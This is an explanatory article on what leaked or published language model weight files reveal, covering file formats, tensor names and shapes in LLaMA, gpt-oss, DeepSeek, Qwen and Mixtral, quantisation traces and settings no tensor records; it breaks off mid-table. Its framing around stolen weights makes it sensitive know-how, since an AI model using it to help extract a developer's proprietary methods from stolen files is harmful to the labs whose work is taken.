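# What leaked language model weights reveal about architecture and training

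## What do leaked model files contain?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from its architecture (its layers, their sizes and how they connect) and its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learned in training. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Sometimes the files leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Anyone who has the files can study them directly, without prompting the model. Other developers publish their weights deliberately. The same methods work on published and leaked files, so much of the evidence about what the files reveal comes from open models.

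What leaked weights reveal matters because developers guard their research methods as well as their weights. "Lock Down the Labs", part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, named both as the key assets of an AI laboratory. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, a thief with the weights can run and fine-tune a finished model at once, but gets only that model. A thief who has the methods can apply them to one model after another, given enough chips, data and engineers. Such methods are valuable because they reduce the computation that models need. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A footnote in the RAND report acknowledges that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind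 them. The report also mentions training tricks that outsiders cannot detect from a system's behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether those tricks stay hidden from someone who has the weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model today is a transformer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines a transformer as an input layer that maps text to a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a stack of layers that each apply self-attention and then a feed-forward network, and an output layer. For example, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the size of each part of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

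A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. That number identifies one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 the row is a vector of 768 numbers, which represents the token from then on. GPT-2 adds a second vector of the same length for the token's position in the text. Its table of positions has 1,024 rows, so its context length, the most tokens it can process at once, is 1,024.

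In an attention layer, each token's vector picks up information from other tokens. The layer multiplies every vector by learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. It scores each query against the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Several such mechanisms, called heads, run in parallel with separate matrices, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes. The network then adds their output to the layer's input vectors (a "residual connection"). GPT-2 stores the query, key and value matrices together as a single 768 by 2,304 matrix, where the second dimension is three times the first.

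The feed-forward network works on each position separately and consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. In GPT-2, the first matrix widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second brings it back to 768. One attention layer and one feed-forward network make a block, and GPT-2 has 12 blocks of the same shape, each with its own weights. After the last block, an output matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities for the next token.

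Newer models keep this plan but change the proportions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks down the larger of two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 36 layers and 116.83 billion weights: 114.71 billion in the feed-forward networks, 0.96 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion in the embedding and output matrices. The feed-forward networks hold so many of the weights because the model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to four of them. As a result, the model uses only about 5.1 billion weights to process each token.

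### A model folder, file by file

A checkpoint is a set of files that holds a model's weights at one point during training or at its end. The files store the weights as tensors, which are named arrays with a fixed shape, such as a 768 by 2,304 matrix in GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a typical case. Its main folder on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, contains the following.

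| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tensor files | 4.06 to 4.63 GB each | The weights |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 54.5 kB | A list of tensor names, with the file that holds each |
| config.json | 2.09 kB | Settings that a program needs to build the network |
| tokenizer.json and two small companions | 27.9 MB | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text |
| chat_template.jinja | 16.7 kB | The layout that turns a conversation into one text |
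| generation_config.json | 177 bytes | Defaults for producing text, such as the tokens that end an answer |
| README, licence and usage policy | under 12 kB each | Documentation |

The 15 tensor files total about 65 GB, or roughly four and a half bits per weight. Models usually train with 16 bits or more per weight, so OpenAI has shrunk the files by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits and loses some precision. According to the model card, the experts' weights take 4.25 bits each, so any statistics later run on them will use rounded numbers.

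The tensor files use a format called safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists in readable text each tensor's name, number type, shape and place in the file. The rest of the file contains the weights, packed without gaps. A program can therefore list all the tensors without loading any weights. Older PyTorch files often use another format, pickle, which is hazardous when the source is anonymous because opening the file can run arbitrary code.

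The configuration file is tiny compared with the tensors. OpenAI's release includes a second, even shorter one in a subfolder, listed at 377 bytes. A third party's copy on Hugging Face, *AlphaMind / original /config.json*, shows all sixteen settings, including 36 layers, 128 experts per layer, 4 experts per token, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers.

Some releases also include inference code, the program that runs the finished model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has included it with several models. In Hugging Face's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a copy of the folder for a large 2026 model, the inference code includes 827 lines that define the network and 536 lines of low-level routines for the chips. A separate 744-line script serves as the chat template.

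A leak can lack any of these files except the tensors. A missing index matters little, because the headers hold the same names. Without the configuration file, an analyst can work out most sizes from the shapes of the tensors, but needs other evidence for some settings that the tensors don't record. A missing tokenizer is a bigger loss. The embedding matrix of gpt-oss-120b would still have 201,088 rows, but nobody could look up which piece of text each row represents.

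Missing inference code matters more when a model's design is unusual. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode for a transformer in about 50 lines, and an engineer can use existing software for a conventional model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, has nonstandard attention layers and residual connections, so someone with only its tensors would have to guess what several of them are for.

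Other leaks arrive as a single file. The GGUF format, which people use to run models on their own computers, puts the configuration, tokenizer and tensors together. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires a field for the architecture's name and recommends many more. According to the documentation page *gguf format*, the usual ones include the context length, the embedding width and the number of layers and heads. Optional fields give the model's name, its author and the person who quantised it. Whoever makes the file fills these in, so they are only a lead.

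Every version of the folder normally lacks the training code, training data, training logs and optimizer state. OpenAI's listing, for example, includes none of them. Optimizer state is the data kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of text. AdamW, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight. A developer needs those averages to resume an interrupted training run, but the finished model works without them, so publishers leave them out.

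What a leak contains depends a good deal on where the files came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list training checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned code repositories among the poorly guarded places where methods can leak. A thief who copies files from a training cluster might therefore learn more than one who copies a deployed model.

### Four ways to learn from the files

The easiest way to learn about a model's architecture from its files is to read the names and shapes of its tensors. In gpt-oss-120b, an embedding matrix of 201,088 by 2,880 gives the vocabulary size and the network's width. Two matrices of that size hold 1.16 billion weights, which matches the figure in OpenAI's model card. This evidence is close to certain because a network cannot run with tensors of the wrong shape.

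An analyst can also compute statistics on the weights, such as the mean and spread of a tensor, its norm (a measure of overall size), or its singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Training choices, such as the optimizer, may affect the weights in ways that show up in these statistics. Conclusions drawn this way are only probable, and the analyst needs reference models whose training is known to reach them.

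Two training runs that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even when the design is the same. So if the tensors of a leaked model closely match those of a published one, a common origin is by far the most likely explanation. Finding such a match requires having the right model to compare with.

Finally, an analyst can test a reconstruction by running the network. If the configuration file is missing, the analyst can guess the settings, rebuild the network and measure how well it predicts each next token in ordinary text. Wrong settings usually produce bad predictions, but not always. Some attention layers in gpt-oss-120b attend to only the most recent 128 tokens, and a reconstruction without this limit would give the same results on any text shorter than that. The test text therefore has to be long enough, or unusual enough, for the setting to affect the predictions.

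Running the network this way still counts as inspection, because the analyst uses the outputs only to check whether the parts are put together correctly. Querying, which an ordinary customer can do without the files, means treating the model's answers as evidence about its history, for instance by asking which company made it or prompting it to reproduce its training data.

Leaked files and outside access can reveal the same facts, but by different methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have extracted embedding matrices from OpenAI's models through normal paid access, and that outsiders may partly infer an architecture from a model's outputs and response times. Someone who has the files can read this information directly.

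### Architecture, hyperparameters and recipe

Model files are much better evidence for some kinds of choice than for others. They clearly show the number of layers, which is part of the architecture. The copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's configuration file on Hugging Face gives 61 layers, and because every layer has its own tensors, an analyst could count them even without that file.

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen by the developer rather than learned during training. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the learning rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of training. The model's configuration file does not include these figures. Some sources, including ggml's specification, use the word more loosely to cover the number of layers and other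 sizes. The narrow sense is more useful for studying leaked files, because it separates learning rates from sizes, which can be read from the tensors.

The training recipe is everything someone would need to reproduce the model: data, hyperparameters, the order of the stages, code and know-how. DeepSeek, for example, trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models for different domains and merged their skills into a single model by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. The released files contain only the final weights, with no separate tensors for the specialists.

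Configuration files can also include training hyperparameters. DeepSeek's has a field for the spread of the random numbers that fill the tensors before training, set to 0.02. This value plays no part in running the finished model. But 0.02 is also a common default in the software that writes such files, so the entry is weak evidence of what DeepSeek did.

A published folder can make the model files look more revealing than they are. DeepSeek's folder includes a README and a technical report alongside the tensors, and the account of the specialists comes from the README. A thief who copied only the tensors and the configuration file would still know about the 61 layers, but would have to look for traces of everything else in the tensors' values.

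## Which design choices do tensor names and shapes reveal?

Meta's LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, is a good first case because many later models are variations on its design. Its files hold 291 tensors, nine in each of the 32 layers and three outside them. In Hugging Face's naming scheme, the matrix that produces the queries in the first layer is `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, so the name gives the layer, the part of the layer and what the matrix does. Multiplying the dimensions of each tensor and adding the results gives the model's exact parameter count.

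| Tensors | Shape of each | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output matrices of one layer | 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
| Three feed-forward matrices of one layer | 4,096 × 11,008, in either order | 135,266,304 |
| Two normalisation vectors of one layer | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| One layer in total | | 202,383,360 |
| All 32 layers | | 6,476,267,520 |
| Embedding matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
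| Final normalisation vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Output matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Whole model | | 6,738,415,616 |

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) round this total to 6.7 billion in *LLaMA*. The 65 normalisation vectors contribute only 266,240 weights, but omitting them would still make the count wrong, so an exact match is a good check that no tensor is missing.

The shape of the embedding matrix gives a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096. Some developers save memory by reusing this matrix at the end of the network, but the separate output matrix shows that Meta did not. The number of rows is an upper limit on the vocabulary, because developers sometimes add unused rows. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists a 2026 model, Inkling 2 Mini, with 200,058 tokens and an embedding matrix padded to 201,024 rows.

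GPT-2 has two feed-forward matrices per layer and LLaMA has three, which indicates a gated design. Two of LLaMA's matrices each widen the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 11,008. The network passes one of the results through a non-linear function and multiplies it by the other, and the third matrix brings the product back to 4,096. Touvron and colleagues call their version SwiGLU and set its width at two thirds of four times the network's width, so that three matrices hold as many weights as two would at the full four times. The formula gives 10,922.67, and rounding up to a multiple of 256 gives 11,008.

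The 256 comes from the small settings file that accompanied the original model. The Hugging Face user nyanko7 posted a copy in *LLaMA-7B*. The file omits the feed-forward width and lists the vocabulary size as −1, a placeholder, so the tensors are the better source for both numbers.

The normalisation steps rescale each vector to a standard size and then multiply it by a learned vector. The older method, LayerNorm, usually also adds a second learned vector. LLaMA has no such second vectors, which fits RMSNorm, the method that Touvron and colleagues report. LLaMA also lacks a learned table of positions like GPT-2's, because it marks positions with a fixed rotation.

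The shapes of the square attention matrices don't reveal the number of heads. A width of 4,096 could mean 32 heads of 128 numbers each or 64 heads of 64. In several newer designs, other tensors reveal the number.

### Attention variants

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. This cache becomes very large on long texts. Most methods for shrinking it change the shapes of the attention tensors.

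Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the query matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, but the key and value matrices are each 8,192 by 1,024 (Pooni, 2025). Eight query heads share each pair of key and value heads, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. If the key matrix were as wide as a single head, all the query heads would share it. MindSpore's documentation page *configuration deepseek* lists this as multi-query attention.

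The query matrix's output need not be as wide as the network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is 2,880 numbers wide, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, each of 64 numbers. The queries therefore have 4,096 numbers, and the keys and values have 512 each. With these sizes, the four attention matrices hold 26.5 million weights per layer and 0.96 billion over 36 layers, which matches the card's total for attention.

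Many recent models also normalise each query and key before comparing them, which stops the scores from growing too large during training. This adds two short vectors to each attention layer, usually with `q_norm` and `k_norm` in their names. If all heads share one vector, its length is the size of a head, which can be used to work out the number of heads. If each head has its own normalisation weights, as *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports for the Chinese model MiniMax-M2, the vector is longer. The absence of these vectors doesn't prove that a model skips this normalisation. Raschka lists an 816-billion-weight model, released by Meta in October 2026, that normalises queries and keys without a learned scale and so stores no tensor for it.

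gpt-oss has no such normalisation, but its attention layers contain a different small tensor, named `sinks`, with one number per head. In ordinary attention, a head's proportions must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful to it. The proportion for token j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens, where s is the score. OpenAI adds a learned term, exp(b), to the bottom of that fraction. The proportions can now add up to less than one, and if b is large enough the head attends to almost nothing. Since there is one b per head, the length of the tensor is the head count, 64.

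The shape of this tensor also rules out a related design, in which the sink has its own key and value vectors. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that gpt-oss has no value vector for the sink and so cannot add information to the output through it. The paper suggests that the model may still use very large activations on the first token for that purpose. Tensor shapes can't confirm or refute this hypothesis, because it concerns the model's behaviour.

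DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is the easiest of these designs to recognise. It compresses each token's vector to a short code, stores only the code, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the usual single query matrix with a compressing matrix followed by an expanding one, and it treats keys and values similarly. The source code of vLLM, a program for running models, shows how each size follows from the settings. The settings in DeepSeek's technical report (2024) give the following shapes.

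| Tensor | Numbers in | Numbers out |
|---|---|---|
| `q_a_proj` | 7,168 | 1,536 |
| `q_b_proj` | 1,536 | 24,576 |
| `kv_a_proj_with_mqa` | 7,168 | 576 |
| `kv_b_proj` | 512 | 32,768 |
| `o_proj` | 16,384 | 7,168 |

The matrix that compresses keys and values outputs 576 numbers, but the matrix that expands them takes only 512 as input. The other 64 are a separate part of the key that carries the token's position. *Anatomy of an LLM* (2025) explains that queries and keys have position information in this design, but values do not.

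These shapes are enough to work out the number of heads. `o_proj` takes in the values of all the heads, which total 16,384 numbers. `kv_b_proj` outputs 32,768 numbers, which are those values and the part of the keys that doesn't encode position, so that part of the keys also has 16,384 numbers. The queries need a part of the same size to compare with it. They have 24,576 numbers in total, which leaves 8,192 for position. Each head's query uses 64 of these, so there are 128 heads. The layer caches 576 numbers per token, while ordinary attention with the same heads would cache 32,768.

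Later DeepSeek models add a small module, the indexer, that selects which earlier tokens get full attention. Its tensors have `indexer` in their names. Other companies have adopted the idea, and an indexer can be added to an existing model. According to Raschka, Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, by training its Kimi K3 further and converting 24 attention layers to this sparse form. The indexer in those layers has 32 heads of 128 numbers each. Someone with both models' files could see the change from the list of tensors alone. The tensors don't reveal the limit of 2,048 selected tokens, because it is a setting and no tensor has that size.

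### Hybrids with recurrent layers

Some models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size running summary at each token, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution*, a tally of designs in the catalogue, lists 15 models that combine attention with one family of recurrent layers and 7 that use another.

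Qwen3.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026, belongs to the larger group. Ollama's *qwen3.5:35b* lists every tensor in a version with about 35 billion weights and 40 layers. Layers 0, 1 and 2 have tensors such as `ssm_conv1d`, `ssm_alpha` and `ssm_beta`, and no separate key or value matrix. Layer 3 has ordinary query, key and value matrices. The pattern then repeats, with attention in every fourth layer.

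The shapes show how the recurrent layers work. `ssm_conv1d` is 4 by 8,192 because the layer first blends each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. `ssm_alpha` and `ssm_beta` each turn the token's vector into 32 numbers, one per head. The alpha numbers control how fast the running summary fades, and the beta numbers control how strongly the new token overwrites it. The prefix `ssm`, chosen by whoever wrote the conversion software, is a little misleading. It stands for state-space model, a family that includes the Mamba layers in Raschka's smaller group, but Raschka puts Qwen's hybrids with DeltaNet. The `ssm_beta` tensor is better evidence of the design than the prefix.

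The attention layers also have an unusually large query matrix. Their normalisation vectors are 256 long and the output matrix takes 4,096 inputs, so there are 16 heads of 256 each. The query matrix, however, has 8,192 outputs, twice as many as 16 heads need. The extra outputs form a gate that scales each head's output before the next step, a feature that *LLM Architecture Evolution* also records for an earlier Qwen model. An analyst who didn't know about such gates could still tell from the sizes that half of the query matrix had some other purpose.

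### Experts and routers

Tensor shapes also reveal the dimensions of a mixture of experts. In the same listing, each layer of Qwen3.5 has three large feed-forward tensors, two of 2,048 by 512 by 256 and one of 512 by 2,048 by 256. There are 256 experts, each 512 wide, and the network is 2,048 wide. The three tensors hold 805 million weights per layer and 32.2 billion over the 40 layers, nearly all of the model's weights.

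The router is a 2,048-by-256 matrix that gives each token a score for every expert. Three more matrices, with `shexp` in their names and no third dimension, form a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router. Another tensor, 2,048 by 1, produces a single number that scales the shared expert's output. The number of experts the router chooses for each token, 8 in Qwen3.5, is recorded in the metadata and can't be worked out from the router's shape.

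Other files store each expert separately, under names that include its number. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 numbered experts and one shared expert in each of 58 layers, while its first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million weights in total. The numbered experts therefore hold 654 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

Comparing the router with the experts can reveal less obvious choices. Raschka describes a November 2026 model from the Chinese company Meituan with 768 learned experts and 128 identity experts, which return their input unchanged and need no weights. Its router scores 896 options, but only 768 of them have tensors. In Meta's October model, the experts take in 4,096 numbers although the network is 8,192 wide, so an extra matrix must shrink the vectors before they reach the experts. Several other 2026 models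 do the same.

Weights copied from a server that was running a model may include more experts than the model's design specifies. DeepSeek duplicates its busiest experts when serving its model to spread the load, and vLLM's code counts "logical" and "physical" experts separately for this reason. A memory dump from such a system could contain more than 256 experts in a layer, but the duplicates would have identical weights, so they would be easy to remove.

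### Two training choices in DeepSeek-V3's files

Tensor shapes mostly reveal architecture, but a few tensors also point to how the developer trained the model. DeepSeek-V3 has two clear examples, one in the router and one after the last layer.

Routers tend to favour a few experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) explains that this leaves expensive chips idle and some experts poorly trained. Developers commonly counter this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the training objective. The penalty applies only during training, and it can interfere with the model's main task of predicting text.

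DeepSeek used another method, which its researchers had proposed earlier in 2024. Each expert has a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, and the original scores still determine how much each chosen expert's output counts.

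Without these biases the router would pick different experts, so they stay in the finished model's files as a tensor of 256 numbers named `e_score_correction_bias`. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, creates this tensor only if the settings call for the routing method "noaux_tc", and fills it with zeros at the start. Nonzero values are thus good evidence that training adjusted the biases. The updates move in fixed steps, so the gaps between the values could in principle give the step size, if the files keep enough precision. DeepSpeed's *fix(autoep+muon)*, a change to another training library, carries the biases over for Moonlight, a smaller model with the same routing, so that the choice of experts matches the original.

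However, DeepSeek also used a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, and no tensor records it. "Auxiliary-loss-free" therefore describes the main method but isn't strictly true of the whole run. Configuration files for this family have a field for the strength of such a loss, but the value there may be just a default. MindSpore's documentation gives a default of 0.001, ten times the value in DeepSeek's report.

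DeepSeek-V3 has a module after its last main layer for multi-token prediction, a training method in which the model learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one. According to DeepSeek's guide to the weight files, the main layers are numbered 0 to 60 and the module is stored as layer 61. The module contains an ordinary layer, two normalisation vectors (`enorm` and `hnorm`) and a matrix called `eh_proj`, and it shares its embedding matrix and output head with the main model. It normalises the main network's vector for the current position and the embedding of the next token, then joins them end to end. `eh_proj` reduces the resulting 14,336 numbers to 7,168, and the ordinary layer uses these to predict one token further ahead.

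Counting the weights can also reveal the module. According to a copy of DeepSeek's README, the files on Hugging Face contain 685 billion weights, with 671 billion in the main model and 14 billion in the module. The 14 billion includes the embedding and output matrices that the module shares with the main model.

A module that predicts tokens further ahead is good evidence of multi-token prediction in training, but developers also add such modules to finished models purely to speed them up. The main model checks the module's guesses for several tokens at once, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. Tencent's Hy4 came out in August 2026 with a multi-token prediction layer, and the November version in Raschka's catalogue has a five-layer "drafter" instead. A drafter trained after the main model would not have affected how the main model learned. To tell the cases apart, an analyst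 would need to know the designs in use or find further evidence in the weights.

A missing prediction module is even weaker evidence, because the main network works without it and people who convert or fine-tune a model often leave it out. For example, Nous Research released a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B without one in November 2026.

### Number formats

The number format of each tensor can hint at how the developer trained the model. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit format, or a mixture of 16 and 32 bits. Lower precision makes training cheaper but harder to keep stable, so rivals would like to know which developers have trained successfully with it.

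Dividing the size of the files by the number of weights gives the average storage per weight. According to Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both take up 1.56 terabytes, but Hy4 has about 780 billion weights, including its prediction layer, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Hy4 therefore uses 16 bits per weight and Kimi K3 about 4.5.

Low-precision training can leave traces in a model's files, as it did in DeepSeek-V3. Most of the model's large matrices are stored in FP8, an 8-bit format. Eight bits can't cover a wide range of magnitudes, so each block of 128 by 128 weights has its own multiplier, stored in a tensor whose name ends in `weight_scale_inv`. A matrix of 7,168 by 1,536 therefore has 56 by 12 multipliers. DeepSeek's report describes training with FP8 arithmetic and the same block size, so here the storage format matches the training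 method. The released weights are still a rounded copy of the 32-bit master weights, which DeepSeek kept during training but did not release.

The same tensors could have come from a model trained entirely in 16 bits. Tencent published Hy3, the predecessor of Hy4, in a full-size version of 598 gigabytes and an FP8 version of 300. Someone who had only the smaller version could easily conclude that Tencent trained in 8 bits. Which tensors stay in higher precision doesn't reveal the training precision either. DeepSeek kept the embeddings, the router and the normalisation steps out of FP8 during training, but people who convert finished models tend to keep the same parts in higher precision. Nebius' *weights conversion*, a script that converts fine-tuned models to 4 bits, exempts all three, along with attention. It also writes a matching entry into the configuration file, so the result looks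 as if it had always been in that format.

gpt-oss falls between these cases. Its experts are in MXFP4, where 32 four-bit weights share one eight-bit multiplier, which accounts for the average of 4.25 bits. The model card reports that OpenAI applied this format during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So the 4-bit tensors do reflect part of the training, but they are no evidence that the far larger first stage ran in 4 bits. OpenAI trained on Nvidia's H100 chips, and vLLM (2025) notes that native support for MXFP4 came with the next generation.

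Packed formats also cause errors in automatic parameter counts. According to vLLM, two 4-bit numbers share one 8-bit unit, so counting units gives half the true number of weights. The Hugging Face page for a third party's repacked copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lists 19 billion parameters, though the model has 117 billion.

Conversion can also remove evidence. NVIDIA's published instructions for converting DeepSeek-V3 from FP8 to BF16 include deleting the quantisation entry from the configuration file and setting the number of prediction modules to zero. Someone who received only the converted files would see an ordinary 16-bit model, with no sign of FP8 in the headers.

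Weights converted from FP8 to BF16 keep their FP8 rounding. An 8-bit format has at most 256 different values, so each block of 16,384 weights still contains at most 256 distinct numbers after conversion. A block that had always been in BF16 would normally contain many more. An analyst could detect this in seconds and conclude that the model had once been in FP8, but could not tell from this whether that was during or after training.

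### Renamed and fused tensors

A developer who expected a leak could rename the tensors, but renaming hides little. Programmers already rename tensors routinely for harmless reasons. The query-compressing matrix is named `wq_a` in DeepSeek's own code and `q_a_proj` in other software, and vLLM changes `gate_up_proj_blocks` to `w13_weight` when it loads gpt-oss. The shapes stay the same, so an engineer can usually match the two sets of names in a few minutes.

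If someone stripped every name from LLaMA-7B, the files would still contain two matrices of 32,000 by 4,096, 128 square matrices, 96 matrices with a side of 11,008, and 65 vectors. Anyone familiar with transformers would recognise 32 layers, each with four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. The shapes would not reveal which square matrix made the queries, or which of two identically shaped normalisation vectors came first. If the tensors were still in a regular order, there would be 24 ways to assign the attention matrices, two ways to assign the two widening feed-forward matrices and two ways to assign the vectors. An analyst could run the model with each of the 96 combinations and see which one predicts text. If the layers had been shuffled too, the analyst would also need to examine the weight values.

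Fusing joins several matrices into one so that a chip can do their work in a single step, but their separate sizes can usually still be worked out. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, a fused query, key and value matrix would output 10,240 numbers. The attention output matrix takes in 8,192, which must be the width of the queries, and the remaining 2,048 are split evenly between keys and values. vLLM fuses DeepSeek's two compressing matrices into one that outputs 2,112 numbers. The normalisation vectors have lengths of 1,536 and 512, which give the sizes of the two compressed parts, and the remaining 64 numbers are the position part.

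Some changes do alter the shapes. A converter can copy each shared key head once for every query head that uses it, which makes grouped-query attention look like ordinary multi-head attention. vLLM makes such copies when it splits a model across more chips than there are key heads. The copies are identical, so comparing the heads would expose them. A developer could also multiply a compressing matrix by the expanding matrix that follows it and store only the large product. In DeepSeek-V3, a normalisation step between the two matrices prevents merging them exactly. In a design without that step, the product's shape would no longer show the compression, but its singular values would, because the number of nonzero singular values can't exceed the size of the compressed code.

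Names matter most for parts that outsiders have never seen. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that it was an early preview of Qwen4's architecture. According to Raschka, the model has 125 billion weights in its core and another 51 billion in n-gram embeddings, which are lookup tables for short runs of tokens. If those files had leaked without names or documentation, an analyst would have noticed tables far too large for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. But the shapes would not have shown how the model turns a run of tokens into a row number, which anyone would need to know to use the tables.

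## Which design choices leave no tensor behind?

A tensor holds numbers that training adjusted. A program also needs fixed rules to run the model, such as where to cut a vector into heads or which function to apply between two matrices. Developers choose these rules, and most don't affect any tensor's shape. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts that Mistral released in December 2023, is a convenient example because its settings are public. *Mixtral of Experts (Jan 2024)*, a summary of Mistral's paper from Notes by Lex, lists the main sizes, and configuration files in circulation give the rest.

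| Setting | Value in Mixtral | What the tensors show |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each attention head | 128 | Queries are 4,096 wide, keys 1,024 |
| Experts used per token | 2 | There are 8 experts |
| Activation function | SiLU | The feed-forward networks are gated |
| Rotary base | 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Sliding window | None | Nothing |
| Constant in the normalisation steps | 0.00001 | Nothing |
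| Times each layer runs per token | 1 | There are 32 layers |

### Heads, experts and multipliers

The number of attention heads in Mixtral can't be determined from the shapes of its weight matrices. The key matrix in each layer has 1,024 output rows, which could be 8 heads of 128 numbers or 16 heads of 64. The query matrix has 4,096 output rows, so it would have 32 heads in the first case and 64 in the second. Either way, four query heads share each key head and the key-value cache takes 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, so the shapes are enough to work out how much memory the sharing saves.

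Splitting the same weights into 64 heads of 64 rather than 32 heads of 128 changes what the model computes. Each head computes its own proportions for mixing the values, so 64 heads would mix them in 64 ways and 32 heads in only 32. The network also divides each score by the square root of the head size, which is 11.3 for heads of 128 and 8 for heads of 64. Some newer models have a normalisation vector or a sink tensor that reveals the number of heads, but Mixtral has neither.

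Mixtral's router is a 4,096 by 8 matrix, and it would have that shape whether the model used one expert per token or all eight. The number of experts used per token greatly affects how much computation the model needs. Mixtral has 46.7 billion weights, which can be calculated from the tensor shapes. It uses two experts per token, which involves 12.9 billion of those weights. With one expert it would use 7.2 billion, and with four it would use 24.2 billion.

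The tensors also don't include the rule for combining the experts. According to Notes by Lex, Mixtral picks the two experts with the highest scores and then converts those two scores into proportions. A designer could instead convert all eight scores first and keep the two largest results. If the router gives two experts scores of 2 and 1 and the other six scores of 0, Mixtral's rule weights the two chosen experts at 0.73 and 0.27. The other rule would weight them at 0.46 and 0.17, making the layer's output more than a third smaller.

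Activation functions are the non-linear functions inside the feed-forward networks, and the common ones contain no learned numbers. SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + exp(−x)). GELU, the main alternative, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For an input of 1, SiLU gives 0.73 and GELU gives 0.84. A gated network's matrices would have the same shapes with either function.

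Fixed multipliers are harder to notice. Google's Gemma models multiply each embedding by the square root of the network's width before the first layer, and DeepSeek-V3 multiplies the combined output of its chosen experts by 2.5. During training the weights adapt to whatever multiplier the developer chose, so it can't be inferred from their size. In a plain attention layer, for example, doubling every number in the query matrix and halving the multiplier on the scores gives exactly the same outputs.

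A sliding window, which limits a layer's attention to the most recent tokens, adds no tensors and doesn't change the shape of any. Mistral's earlier 7-billion-weight model used a window of 4,096 tokens and Mixtral attends to its full context, yet their attention matrices have exactly the same shapes.

### Rotary positions and context length

Most recent models mark word order with rotary position embeddings, the fixed rotation that LLaMA uses in place of a learned table. The network splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair number i by the angle

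φ = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the size of a head, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is the base, a number the developer picks. A pair (x, y) becomes (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ). When the network multiplies a rotated query at position m by a rotated key at position n, the rotations partly cancel, so the positions affect the score only through the distance m − n.

A program can compute all of this from b and d, so a checkpoint doesn't need to store it. Some older checkpoints include the precomputed rotation speeds anyway, as a small tensor. The number of speeds is half the head size, and the base can be calculated from their values.

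Each pair completes a full turn after 2π × b^(2i/d) tokens, which is its wavelength. Changing the base doesn't affect the fastest pair but greatly affects the slowest. For heads of 128 numbers, which have 64 pairs, the wavelengths in tokens are as follows.

| Base | Fastest pair | Pair 32 | Slowest pair | Pairs that complete a turn within 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
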